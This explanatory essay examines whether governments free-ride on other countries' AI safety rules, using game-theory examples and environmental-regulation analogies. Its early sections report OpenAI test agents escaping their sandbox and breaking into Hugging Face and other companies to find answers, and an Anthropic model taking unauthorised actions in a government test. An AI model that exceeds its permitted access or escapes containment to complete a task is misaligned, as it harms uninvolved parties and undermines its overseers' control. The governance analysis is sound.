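# Free-riding on foreign developers' safety processes when AI harms are global

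## What are developers' safety processes, and why do their failures cross borders?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety processes are the steps it takes to limit danger while training, testing, securing and using a model, as opposed to the features of the product it sells. Some of the accidents that these processes guard against could hurt people in any country, while the cost of the precautions falls mainly on the developer and its home economy. A government may therefore be tempted to benefit from other countries' strictness while demanding less of its own companies. This is a form of free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for while contributing nothing. People who study AI governance disagree about how strong the temptation is and whether markets or treaties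 can remove it. The answers depend largely on what the processes are and who gets hurt when they fail.

### The main safety processes

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous capabilities to learn what harm it could do. These tests set the model tasks such as breaking into a practice computer system, and the results help show which safeguards the public version needs. To measure the most a model can do, testers switch off some of the protections that customers' versions carry, so the model being tested can be more dangerous than the version customers use.

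That is one reason developers run many tests, and much of training, in "sandboxes". These are separate virtual computers that carry out the model's actions while limiting what those actions can affect outside the sandbox. Some have no internet access.

Developers also guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by controlling which people and programs can access them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

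Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Staff let models write code and run experiments, often with access to company systems, so a model can do damage long before outsiders can use it. Developers monitor this use with software, often another model, that checks the model's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works. The software alerts a human when something looks wrong.

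Finally, a developer can delay training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic did so for several weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei also calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than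 a few months apart.

Every item on this list takes resources. Nolan notes that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, and those engineers were no longer building products to sell.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an online hub where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. (An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) Hugging Face could not name the model behind the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the company had contained the intrusion and gone to law enforcement on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed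 the link on 21 July.

OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could hack, in an environment that gave them no direct internet access. The test was very hard, and some of its tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck found a way out of the environment, shared what they learned and looked for the answers on other companies' computers. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, with a smaller part from its released model GPT‑5.6 Sol. The fullest account of the incident is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

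Hugging Face was the worst affected. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data, though Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The agents also took control of a customer's application at Modal Labs, a cloud company. *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Modal's technology chief confirmed that an account there had been compromised. By late July, OpenAI had counted four accounts on four services, besides Hugging Face, that agents had entered during the episode. OpenAI was also a victim, because agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, but it reported no effect on customer data or on how its products worked.

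The company had chances to stop this earlier. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The tests lacked safeguards that OpenAI already used elsewhere. The company read the chain of thought in many of its large training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold.

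Headlines called the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected the word in an interview for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), saying that the agent had a task to do and cheated. OpenAI speaks of a "warning shot", and a week after the company's first disclosure in July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies petitioned for tools to slow development. The two readings are compatible, because a machine can do damage without rebelling. On either reading, the damage fell on companies that had no say in how OpenAI ran its test.

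The incident is weaker evidence that failures cross borders than that they spread between companies, since Hugging Face and Modal Labs both have their head offices in the United States. But the agents went where they thought the answers were, and they could have reached a server in Paris or Singapore just as easily. A second incident that summer did involve two countries. Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

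### Product standards and process standards

If a regulator had inspected ChatGPT that July and checked only how it behaved for a paying customer, it could well have passed. The problem was how OpenAI handled a different model, which no customer would ever see.

Lawyers and economists describe this difference as one between product standards, which govern what a good must be like when it is sold, and process standards, which govern how it must be made. In *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness* (1993), the legal scholar Richard Stewart explained why the two affect trade so differently. Limits on pesticide residues in food are product standards. A country with strict limits can turn away imports that fail them, so its own farmers do not lose the home market to cheaper food with more residue. Limits on what a factory discharges into a river are process standards. They raise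 the factory's costs, and the country that imposes them cannot offset this disadvantage by acting alone. Countries also have less reason to agree on common process standards, because a difference in production methods does not by itself block trade, and the laxer country may want to keep its advantage. Compliance with process standards is also harder to check.

Strict product standards can spread without a treaty. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after California's strict limits on car exhaust, which others came to follow. Vogel and Kagan (2002) describe the mechanism in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*. A car maker that wants to sell in a large, rich market must meet that market's rules. Once it has redesigned its cars, it would rather build similar ones for every market than maintain two designs. It then has a reason to ask its own government for the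 same strict rule, which costs it nothing extra and burdens local rivals that have not yet adapted. Trade thus raises standards, whereas critics of globalisation had expected a race to the bottom. Vogel's 1995 book, *Trading Up*, made this case, and *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* later provided large-sample evidence consistent with it from developing countries that export cars and car parts.

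Vogel and Kagan expect this effect where the strict market is large relative to the exporter's own, where the exporter's main foreign market is much stricter than its home market, and where compliance costs little compared with what access is worth. They also expect it mostly for standards on products rather than on how they are made. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, whom they cite, explained why using steel as an example. Buyers cannot tell steel from a filthy furnace apart from steel made with the most expensive emission controls, so a foreign mill can sell to the strict country without cleaning up. Research by Jonathan Golub, which they also review, found the same difference within the European Union. Rules on car emissions ended up near the level of the greener members, while rules on production often settled at the lowest common denominator.

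There are exceptions. A European ban on furs from animals caught in leg-hold traps concerned how trappers worked, yet it changed policy in Canada and, to a lesser degree, in the United States. Companies that have already paid for clean production in one country sometimes lobby for strict rules in another, to burden their competitors there. Vogel and Kagan leave open how far such lobbying offsets the usual business pressure for lax rules.

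Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon. Its answers don't show whether the developer's sandboxes held, who could have copied the weights, or whether anyone monitored the model when it worked inside the company. Isolation, weight security and internal monitoring are clearly part of the developer's process rather than the product. The distinction is a little blurred elsewhere, since training a model to stop safely when a task is impossible is a process whose results customers also see. If a model never goes on sale, customers have no product to check. The cep paper *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* calls on the European Commission to clarify how it will treat serious incidents that happen before a model reaches the market, which bears on the European Union's reach over foreign developers. It cites aviation, where independent investigators also examine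 accidents on test flights.

### Why process rules usually follow local harm

Countries do regulate production, often strictly and without waiting for others, because the pollution affects their own people. Residents near a factory breathe its emissions, and they can vote or complain to the government that sets the factory's limits. That government also hears from the factory's owners and workers. It may weigh these interests badly, but the costs and benefits of its rules both fall within its territory.

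On this view, countries can reasonably set different standards. Stewart observes that a country with short, fast rivers, such as Britain, can absorb more water pollution than Germany or France, and that richer societies tend to want cleaner surroundings. Richard Revesz, another legal scholar, argues that competition for industry need not lower every country's standards. Each country weighs the costs of a rule, including lost competitiveness, against the cleaner air its citizens would get, and tightens the rule until the two balance. Stewart accepts much of this argument, but acknowledges that governments can be corrupt or short-sighted, and that uncertainty about each other's reactions can still lead them to set lower standards than they would like.

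The argument fails when there is no local harm. For many years Britain left the sulphur from its power stations uncontrolled because, according to Stewart, most of the damage occurred in Scandinavia and elsewhere abroad. British consumers got the electricity. Economists call such damage an externality, which is a cost or benefit that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision to carry it out. Rules on production tend to be too lax when part of the externality falls on foreigners, because the government that writes the rules isn't accountable to them.

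Some effects of AI training and internal deployment are local. A data centre makes noise and uses power and water, and its neighbours can complain to the local authorities. But an escaped agent or a stolen set of weights can do harm far from the developer, because where the harm occurs depends on which computers are vulnerable and who is trying to do what with them. A government deciding how strictly to regulate its developers' tests would therefore have to count damage in places it does not govern, which it has little reason to do.

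Britain exported most of the damage from its sulphur, whereas a serious AI accident would hit the developer's own country along with others. Stewart's other example, the ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, is a closer match. Every country suffers from the extra ultraviolet light, including those that release the chemicals, so all would gain if all cut back. But each country pays the whole cost of its own cuts and gets only part of the benefit, so it may do nothing and still enjoy whatever protection the others provide.

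### Safety as a global public good

A good is public if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can shut others out. It is a global public good if its benefits reach the whole world, as with a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. In 2025 Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asked how well AI safety fits this description. In their account, a company bears the costs of safety but cannot capture the benefits, because these go to everyone. Countries may reason the same way, each spending less than it should because it can benefit from what others spend.

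The public good here is the lower risk of disaster. If OpenAI's sandboxes contain its models, everyone with a computer on the internet is a little safer, and OpenAI cannot charge them for that protection. A method for isolating a model is not necessarily a public good, because a company can keep it secret or license it to selected partners.

Only some harms have this character. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice hurts the person who asked, and a biased hiring program hurts applicants in the countries where employers use it. Those countries can protect their residents with rules about the product on sale, whatever happens in the developer's laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face was wider than that but still small, with damage confined to a few organisations. Global harms, which fall on many countries wherever the developer is, come mainly from three sources:

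- Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. Such a system could run on rented or stolen computers in many countries at once.
- Large cyberattacks. Hospitals, banks and power companies across the world depend on much of the same software, so one flaw can expose all of them.
- Engineered pandemics, in which a model helps someone to make a dangerous pathogen. Travellers would carry it across borders however it began.

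Safety processes affect each of these, often before there is a product. Theft of model weights directly harms only the developer, but what happens next depends on the thief, who may want a cheap coding assistant or a weapon.

### Which countries host frontier developers

Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain some influence over a leading laboratory. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, these models are closing the gap and spreading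 advanced abilities beyond the control of any one company or government.

Hugging Face tried models from both groups in July. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading models that their developers run as paid online services. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender handling attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face then turned to GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The model's maker, Z.ai, is a Chinese company (Fortune, 2026).

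Most governments have no frontier developer under their own law, so they can ask for strictness abroad without burdening a company of their own. The choice is harder for governments that do have a frontier developer, above all those of the United States and China, and for any country that hopes to build one. Blomquist and colleagues remark that the gap between countries that build frontier AI and those that mainly use it leaves cooperation on safety to a few key decision-makers.

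## Why would a country want strict rules abroad and lax rules at home?

When strict safety rules mostly protect people outside the country that adopts them, a government may prefer strict rules abroad and lax rules at home. An invented example with three countries shows how this works.

### Three countries, three developers

Suppose the world has three identical countries, A, B and C, each with one frontier developer. Each government chooses once between strict and lax rules for its developer's safety processes. Strict rules cost the home country 10, because engineers move from products to security and models come out later. Each developer under lax rules adds 24 to the world's expected harm, the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. (If the unit is a billion dollars, 24 could stand for a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing $2.4 trillion.) The harm falls equally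 on the three countries, so each bears 8 of the 24 wherever the accident starts.

Country A's result depends on its own rules and on how many of the other two countries are lax:

| Lax countries among B and C | A's result if A is lax | A's result if A is strict |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | −10 |
| One | −16 | −18 |
| Both | −24 | −26 |

If B and C are strict, the only danger comes from A's own developer. A can keep its rules lax and bear 8 of harm, or make them strict and pay 10 to remove the danger. If B and C are both lax, A suffers 16 from their developers whatever it does, and its own choice again adds 8 if lax or 10 if strict. Lax rules leave A better off by 2 in every row. Strict rules in A would also spare B and C 8 of harm each, but A gains nothing from that.

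B and C face the same numbers, so all three go lax and each ends at −24. If all three were strict, each would end at −10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone has a choice that is best whatever the others do, but when everyone makes it, all end up worse off than they could have been. Each country that goes lax reduces its own loss by 2 and adds 16 to the combined losses of the other two. Each switch from strict to lax therefore raises the world's total loss by 14, from 30 when all three are strict to 72 when none is.

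A does best when it is the only lax country, at −8, and worst when it is the only strict one, at −26. Its government can prefer lax rules at home without doubting the danger or wishing anyone ill. It may want B and C to be strict because it is sure that a lax developer does 24 of harm. When either of them tightens its rules, A avoids 8 of harm, which is four times what A gains by staying lax. So A's leaders could sincerely fund research on AI accidents and call for high standards at every summit while keeping the rules lax for their own company.

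Agreeing that accidents are bad for everyone is therefore not enough to make countries adopt strict rules at home. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda that grew out of an international meeting of scientists, stresses that misuse and malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere, and that no country benefits when AI incidents occur. Both statements are true of A, B and C, but all three still choose lax rules.

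Now suppose that the whole harm of 24 falls on the country whose developer causes it. Strict rules still cost 10, but they spare the country that adopts them 24, so each government chooses them without waiting for the others and without a treaty. Each ends at −10. Only the location of the harm has changed, since the danger and the cost of preventing it are the same as before.

### The general condition

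A country's own share of harm is the part of the expected global harm that falls on the country deciding its rules. Free-riding arises when strict rules cost more than this share but less than the total harm. If *c* is the cost of strict rules, *H* the total harm that they prevent and *s* the fraction of it that would fall at home, the condition is

*sH* < *c* < *H*

In the example, strict rules cost a country 10, which is more than the 8 it gains from them but less than the 24 the world gains. If the rules cost less than 8, each country would adopt them for its own sake. If they cost more than 24, the world would be better off without them, and a government that refused them would not be free-riding. Anyone who accuses a lax government of free-riding therefore has to show both that it is avoiding a rule and that the rule would benefit the world more than it costs.

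The range between the two limits widens as the number of countries grows. With twelve equal countries, each would bear only 2 of the 24, so no government acting alone would require a precaution that cost more than 2. With a single world government, the two limits would be the same. Countries also differ in size and exposure, and a country that bore a large enough share of the harm would set strict rules on its own.

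Governments can also choose rules between strict and lax. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models this kind of choice for carbon emissions, where each country can choose any level of cuts. The cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, and each country suffers climate damage in proportion to its share of world output. A country acting alone keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost as much to cut as the damage it would do within that country's borders. A country with a tenth of world output therefore counts only a tenth of the damage. If the world consisted of ten such countries, they would make 10 per cent of the cuts that would be best for them jointly. With countries' actual sizes, Nordhaus puts the figure at about 12 per cent.

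The same reasoning applies to AI rules, though that percentage is specific to carbon and doesn't indicate how strict AI rules would be. Country A would require every precaution that prevents at least 3 units of world harm for each unit it costs, and no others. An alarm that stops a test when a model reaches the internet might qualify, while a six-week delay in training might not. A free-riding government would therefore usually have some rules, so the existence of a safety law is weak evidence against free-riding.

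### Adding a national champion

So far the three developers have not competed with each other. When companies do compete, governments often care a lot about who wins, especially if one of the companies is a national champion, a domestic company that its government favours for economic or strategic reasons. In the early 1990s economists asked how this concern would affect rules for polluting exporters, and called the subject strategic environmental policy.

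*Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade* (Barrett 1994) showed that governments may have a reason to set weak standards for industries that compete abroad in markets with few sellers. Even a standard that looks demanding is weak in this sense if cleaning up one more unit of pollution would cost less than the damage that unit does. It is strong if the cleanup would cost more than the damage.

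The usual model has one firm at home and one abroad, both selling in a third country, and each decides how much to produce. A weaker pollution standard lowers the home firm's costs, so it plans to produce more. The foreign firm expects this and produces less, and some of its profit shifts to the home firm. The home government accepts extra pollution in exchange for that profit. But the foreign government can reason the same way, and if both weaken their standards, neither firm gains an advantage over the other and pollution still increases.

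The three-country example can include this motive. Suppose a lax developer takes 3 of profit from each strict rival. If A is the only lax country, it gains 6 and ends at −2 instead of −8. If A is the only strict country, it loses 6 and ends at −32 instead of −26. When all are lax, no developer takes profit from another, so each country is still at −24. The gap between being lax and being strict rises from 2 to 8 in every row of the table.

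Competition for profit can lead a country to keep lax rules even where free-riding would not. If strict rules cost only 7, less than A's own share of the harm, A would adopt them in the original example and be 1 better off. With profits at stake, it would stay lax and be 5 better off. But in this example, A would still not accept a large harm to its own people. If the whole 24 fell at home, strict rules costing 10 would still leave it 8 better off than lax ones, despite the lost profit.

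Kennedy (1994), in *Equilibrium Pollution Taxes in Open Economies with Imperfect Competition*, separated two effects of such rivalry on pollution taxes. Rent capture, the attempt to win profits for the home industry, lowers them. Pollution shifting gives a government a reason to set them higher, because a high tax drives dirty production abroad, and pollution that stays near the factory moves with it.

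The shifting motive weakens as more of the harm crosses borders. Suppose that strict rules in A simply send its developer's risky work to B, where it does the same 24 of harm:

- If all the harm is local, A escapes the full 24.
- If half is local and half spreads evenly over the three countries, A suffers 16 with the work at home and 4 with the work in B. It gains 12 from the move.
- If all the harm is global, A suffers 8 either way and gains nothing.

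The profit motive does not weaken as harm becomes more global, because a developer loses the same business wherever the harm occurs. When a harm is fully global, a government still has the usual commercial reasons to go easy on its own company, but it no longer has a local reason to push dangerous work elsewhere.

The shifting motive can even reverse. In *Environment and trade*, a survey of this research, Sturm and Ulph (2002) explain that a country may relax its rules to keep production at home if strict rules would only let foreign plants expand and send their pollution back across the border. Economists use the term "leakage" for risky activity moving to places with laxer rules. If the work that moved to B did 30 of harm there because B's developer was more careless, A would suffer 10 instead of 8. Officials in A could then argue, perhaps correctly, that lax rules at home are safer.

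These results about trade are less robust than the arithmetic of free-riding. Barrett also found that a government may do best with strong standards, depending on how firms compete and how many there are. The standard example is price competition, where a strict standard raises the home firm's costs and therefore its price, the foreign firm raises its own price instead of undercutting, and both can earn more. Ulph (1994), in *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade – The Role of Market Conduct*, found that governments set pollution taxes too low even under price competition if firms also invest in research to gain an advantage over each other.

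AI developers compete on price, quality and the computing capacity they have secured, so it isn't obvious which of these models fits them. According to Sturm and Ulph, having several rivals in one country can also favour tougher rules. American developers lose some of their profits by competing with each other, so a rule that restrained them all could in principle raise their combined profits. Evidence from pollution doesn't lend the theory much support either, since Sturm and Ulph summarise studies up to 2002 as showing little sign that states set weak environmental standards to help their industries. The profit motive is plausible for AI, but it depends on details of the market that don't matter to the free-riding argument.

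Barrett also pointed out that a subsidy for exports or for research and development improves competitiveness more efficiently than a weak standard, which helps to distinguish the commercial motive from free-riding. If A's government paid for its developer's precautions out of taxes, the developer would no longer lose sales by being careful, and the commercial reason for lax rules would disappear. The motive to free-ride would remain, because A would still be spending 10 to spare itself 8. Sturm and Ulph add that governments have a reason to use weak standards to improve competitiveness only when something, such as a trade agreement, stops them from using subsidies or tariffs. In AI, a subsidy is a less complete substitute for a weak standard, because money cannot easily make up for the weeks a developer spends on testing, and a government that fears losing a technological lead may care more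 about the delay than the money.

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes governments using AI, privacy and intellectual-property rules to promote national interests, while companies try to capture those rules for themselves. A developer's staff and shareholders can lobby its home government, but the foreigners who would suffer from an accident mostly cannot. The government may therefore count the developer's costs in full while giving too little weight even to harm at home, which would make its rules laxer than the country's own interest justifies.

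### AI safety as an underprovided public good

Writers on AI governance have mostly made the free-riding argument without formal models. In *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* (2023), the philosopher Tim Juvshik compared AI with a city subway, which everyone wants but each resident would rather let others pay for. Juvshik warned that if the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could free-ride and continue their own programmes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discussed a joint international research project on safety, because a public good may be underfunded by default.

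Blomquist and colleagues, researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, developed the argument furthest, applying it to research institutes as well as to companies and states. If many of them rely on each other's spending, the total falls below the level that would be best for all, and economists call the good underprovided. In the three-country example, no country adopts strict rules, even though every country would be 14 better off if all of them did.

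They also describe a state that holds back on safety because it fears that a competitor will put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. They call this a prisoner's dilemma too, so the two ideas are easy to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that countries may have to trade safety measures against progress in domestic AI, particularly if they believe that others are not adopting comparable measures. A government with that fear might tighten its rules if it could be sure that its rivals would do the same, but a pure free rider would not. In the table, A is 2 better off with lax rules whether B and C are strict or lax, so A's government would welcome proof that they are strict but still keep its own rules lax.

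Grey and Segerie (2025) treat racing and free-riding separately in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Their free-riding problems include countries that benefit when others restrict dangerous AI but prefer to keep their own development advantages. In practice, a government may have both motives, and its refusal to regulate will look the same from outside whichever one is behind it.

The same problem can arise after an accident has begun. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the argument to how developers, regulators and operators of critical infrastructure prepare for emergencies. Everyone benefits if somebody can respond quickly, but the burden falls on those who keep staff and equipment in reserve or agree to slow their work.

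Safety research is one way to solve this problem, because it could make strict rules cheaper. Suppose researchers published a cheaper way to isolate models, and this cut the cost of strict rules from 10 to 7. The cost would then be below each country's own share of the harm, so all three would adopt strict rules without an agreement. This supports the Singapore scientists' call for shared safety research more strongly than the common interest in avoiding accidents does, because research can change what each government finds worthwhile.

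Sharing safety research is also open to free-riding if other countries can use the results without paying for the work. Another difficulty is that some safety work makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, which could improve oversight but also help people build riskier applications. A government may refuse to share such work with a rival even if sharing would make its own people safer. Monitoring tools and procedures for handling incidents are more promising to share because they are easier to separate from advances in capability.

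Blomquist and colleagues have reservations about framing safety as a task for all humanity. This framing may make it easier for the few companies and states that create most of the danger to avoid responsibility. Poorer countries may also suspect that common safety requirements would slow their development, as some did in climate negotiations. The paper ends with a list of research questions and does not estimate what safety processes cost or how the harm would be distributed. It makes a good case that AI could meet the conditions for free-riding, but nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether it does.

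### What the argument assumes

The example assumes that a government counts all harm to its own people and none to anyone else, but even a little concern for foreigners can change its choice. A's strict rules leave it 2 worse off and spare foreigners 16, so a government that weighted foreigners' losses at just over an eighth of its own citizens' would choose strict rules. If the rules cost more, or if a smaller share of the harm fell at home, it would need to give foreigners more weight. Nordhaus, whose model also has governments maximise national welfare, acknowledges that history is full of both foolish policies and farsighted ones that consider the welfare of the world.

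Free-riding also requires a government to know roughly how great the danger is. If officials in A think a lax developer does only 9 of harm in total, they will reject rules that cost 10, even if all of that harm falls on A. They may be badly mistaken, but they are not free-riding, and better evidence might change their minds. Evidence has less effect on a free rider, who already accepts that the rules would be good for the world. The evidence would have to raise the estimate of total harm above 30 for A's third to exceed the cost.

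Nobody makes A pay for the damage it does abroad. If A had to compensate B and C in full, a lax developer would cost it the whole 24, and strict rules would be the obvious choice. But if an international fund compensated all victims out of equal contributions from the three countries, A would again pay only 8 and be tempted to keep its rules lax. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a study of liability for AI harm across borders, raises the related objection that state-supported compensation schemes could leave the public with the losses and the companies with the profits, and even encourage a race to the bottom in regulation.

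The governments in the example also choose only once. If they chose again every year and could see each other's choices, B and C could threaten to go lax for good as soon as A did. A would then gain 2 in the first year and lose 14 in every later one. A would accept that only if it counted a loss next year as less than an eighth as bad as the same loss this year. Nordhaus notes that repeated play can support much better outcomes than a single choice, but that this gets harder with many countries, partly because the injured countries are tempted to forgive and start again. The threat also depends on B and C noticing what A has done. A lapse in a developer's internal testing could stay hidden for years, and a bad enough accident would leave no later rounds in which to punish anyone.

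The example leaves out trade, which can make one country's best rules depend on another's. Sturm and Ulph describe how the effect differs between pollution limits and pollution taxes. When one country tightens its standards, its firms produce less and firms in other countries produce more. If another country's government has set a fixed limit on pollution, its firms must clean up all the pollution from their extra output, at a rising cost, which gives the government a reason to loosen the limit. If it taxes pollution instead, the extra output brings extra pollution, which gives the government a reason to raise the tax. Stricter standards abroad can therefore lead a government to loosen or tighten its own, even if it is equally selfish in both cases.

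Finally, the example assumes that harms add up. Each lax developer contributes 24 in harm regardless of what the other two do, so each country that turns strict removes 24. If a single careless developer were enough to cause the whole disaster, A would gain much less from being strict while B was lax, and would lose much more from being the only lax country.

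## Does the outcome depend on the total, the weakest or the best safety effort?

The harms in the example so far add up, but many public goods work differently. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that a group's protection can also depend on the effort of its weakest or strongest member.

Hirshleifer's example of weakest effort was a dike around a circular island. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising the other stretches achieves nothing. Research can work the opposite way, with the greatest effort achieving the breakthrough for everyone and smaller efforts being redundant (Arce and Sandler 2001, *Transnational public goods*). The economists Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett used the distinction to explain why countries manage some global problems better than others. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) discussed asteroids, polio and climate change, which fit the best,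 weakest and total effort cases fairly well. One country could deflect an asteroid on behalf of all. Polio can spread again from the last country that has it. The climate responds to the total of everyone's emissions.

### The three-country example again

Suppose strict rules still cost a country 10, and each country still loses 24 when all three developers are lax, for a world total of 72. In the original example, each lax developer causes a third of this harm. If the weakest effort determines the outcome, a single lax developer causes all of it, and a second or third adds nothing. If the best effort determines the outcome, a single strict developer is enough to protect everyone.

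| Lax countries among B and C | Weakest effort decides: A lax | Weakest effort decides: A strict | Best effort decides: A lax | Best effort decides: A strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −24 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| One | −24 | −34 | 0 | −10 |
| Both | −24 | −34 | −24 | −10 |

When the outcome depends on the weakest effort, A cannot free-ride on B and C, because its own lax rules would undo the protection that theirs provide. If both are strict, A does better by being strict too, with a payoff of −10 instead of −24. But if either is lax, the disaster happens anyway, and strict rules only add 10 to A's losses. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, all strict and all lax, in which no country gains by changing its rules alone. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to be strict if it expects the others to be, and lax if it does not.

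A's choice now depends on how far it trusts B and C to be strict. On average, A does better with strict rules if the chance that both are strict is, in its view, above 10/24, or about 42 per cent. If A judges the two countries separately, it needs to be about 65 per cent sure of each. With twelve countries, it would need to be 92 per cent sure of each of the other eleven. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* reached a related result for computer security. When reliability depends on the weakest effort and people differ in how hard they find it to be careful, adding more people makes a system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard.

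In the best-effort columns, A has the opposite incentive. If another country is strict, A saves 10 by being lax, but if no other country is, A would rather lose 10 by being strict than lose 24. In the stable outcomes, exactly one country is strict and the other two free-ride. This keeps the world's total loss to 10, the lowest possible, but each country wants another to be the strict one. If they choose at the same time and cannot agree on who will be strict, each may take the chance of being lax in the hope that another won't be. In the equilibrium where all three are strict with the same probability, each is strict about 35 per cent of the time, and nobody is strict 27 per cent of the time.

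The range of costs at which countries free-ride on strict rules also differs between the cases. When harms add up, countries free-ride if the cost is between 8 and 24. When the best effort decides the outcome, the range is 24 to 72, because no country will adopt rules that cost more than the 24 it would save itself, however much the others would gain. When the weakest effort decides and the countries are identical, there is no such range, because any rule worth its cost to the world is also worth its cost to each country, provided the others keep it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the idea on volunteers and found the least free-riding when the weakest effort decided and the most when the best effort did.

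An assurance game also requires each country to have enough to lose. If a single lax developer were enough to cause the disaster but A's own loss were 8 instead of 24, A would stay lax even if both its neighbours were strict. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises a similar worry about companies. It warns that one careless developer could devastate the whole AI industry, but predicts that developers will still cut corners because most of the cost would fall on their competitors.

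### Escaped systems and stolen weights

The escape of a dangerous system seems the obvious example of weakest effort. If a system could spread across the world's computers and resist every attempt to stop it, good sandboxes elsewhere would not help after a single escape. Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link idea to unsafe development in general, comparing it to a disease that starts in one place and crosses borders. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly says that reckless development at any one company threatens the employees of all the others.

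But a lax developer may avoid disaster by luck. Suppose each lax developer has a 1 per cent chance of letting such a system escape. The chance of disaster is then 1 per cent with one lax developer, 1.99 per cent with two and 2.97 per cent with three. The total risk is almost exactly the sum of the individual risks, so the original table applies and developers are still tempted to free-ride, even though a single escape would ruin everyone.

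Now suppose each lax developer takes the same 1 per cent risk in each of 200 separate tests. One lax developer has about an 87 per cent chance of causing the disaster, and a second raises the chance of disaster only to 98 per cent. The first accounts for most of the expected damage. So an escape fits the weakest-effort case only if lax practice makes a disaster likely. Two governments could agree on how bad an escape would be and still be mistaken about which kind of game they are in, because they disagree about its probability.

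The weakest safety effort determines the outcome only if the escape is also uncontrollable. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026 and did limited damage. A similar escape at another company would have added more victims, so when damage is limited, the outcome depends on the total effort.

Theft of weights fits the weakest-effort case better, at least among developers with similar models. A thief can choose which developer to steal from, so better security at one may only send the thief to another. The fit is worse when one developer is far ahead, because its weights are the ones worth stealing and its security matters more than anyone else's. If an open-weight model can do the same harm, nobody needs to steal anything. Securing a leading model's weights therefore helps only for the months until an open model catches up, though that delay may still be very valuable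 if defenders use it.

### Misuse and cyberattacks

Harm from everyday misuse looks more like a sum, because each model that helps criminals can add to the number of frauds and break-ins, and an attack on one hospital doesn't prevent an attack on another. In that case the original example applies, including the temptation to free-ride.

Grey and Segerie argue that one company's strong security offers limited protection if competitors deploy vulnerable systems that bad actors can exploit. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the model with the weakest safeguards may determine what attackers can do. The outcome depends more on the weakest safety effort when attackers can switch models easily. A skilled group could switch in an afternoon, while a less skilled criminal might give up after a few refusals. The model with the weakest safeguards may also not be capable enough for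 the attack.

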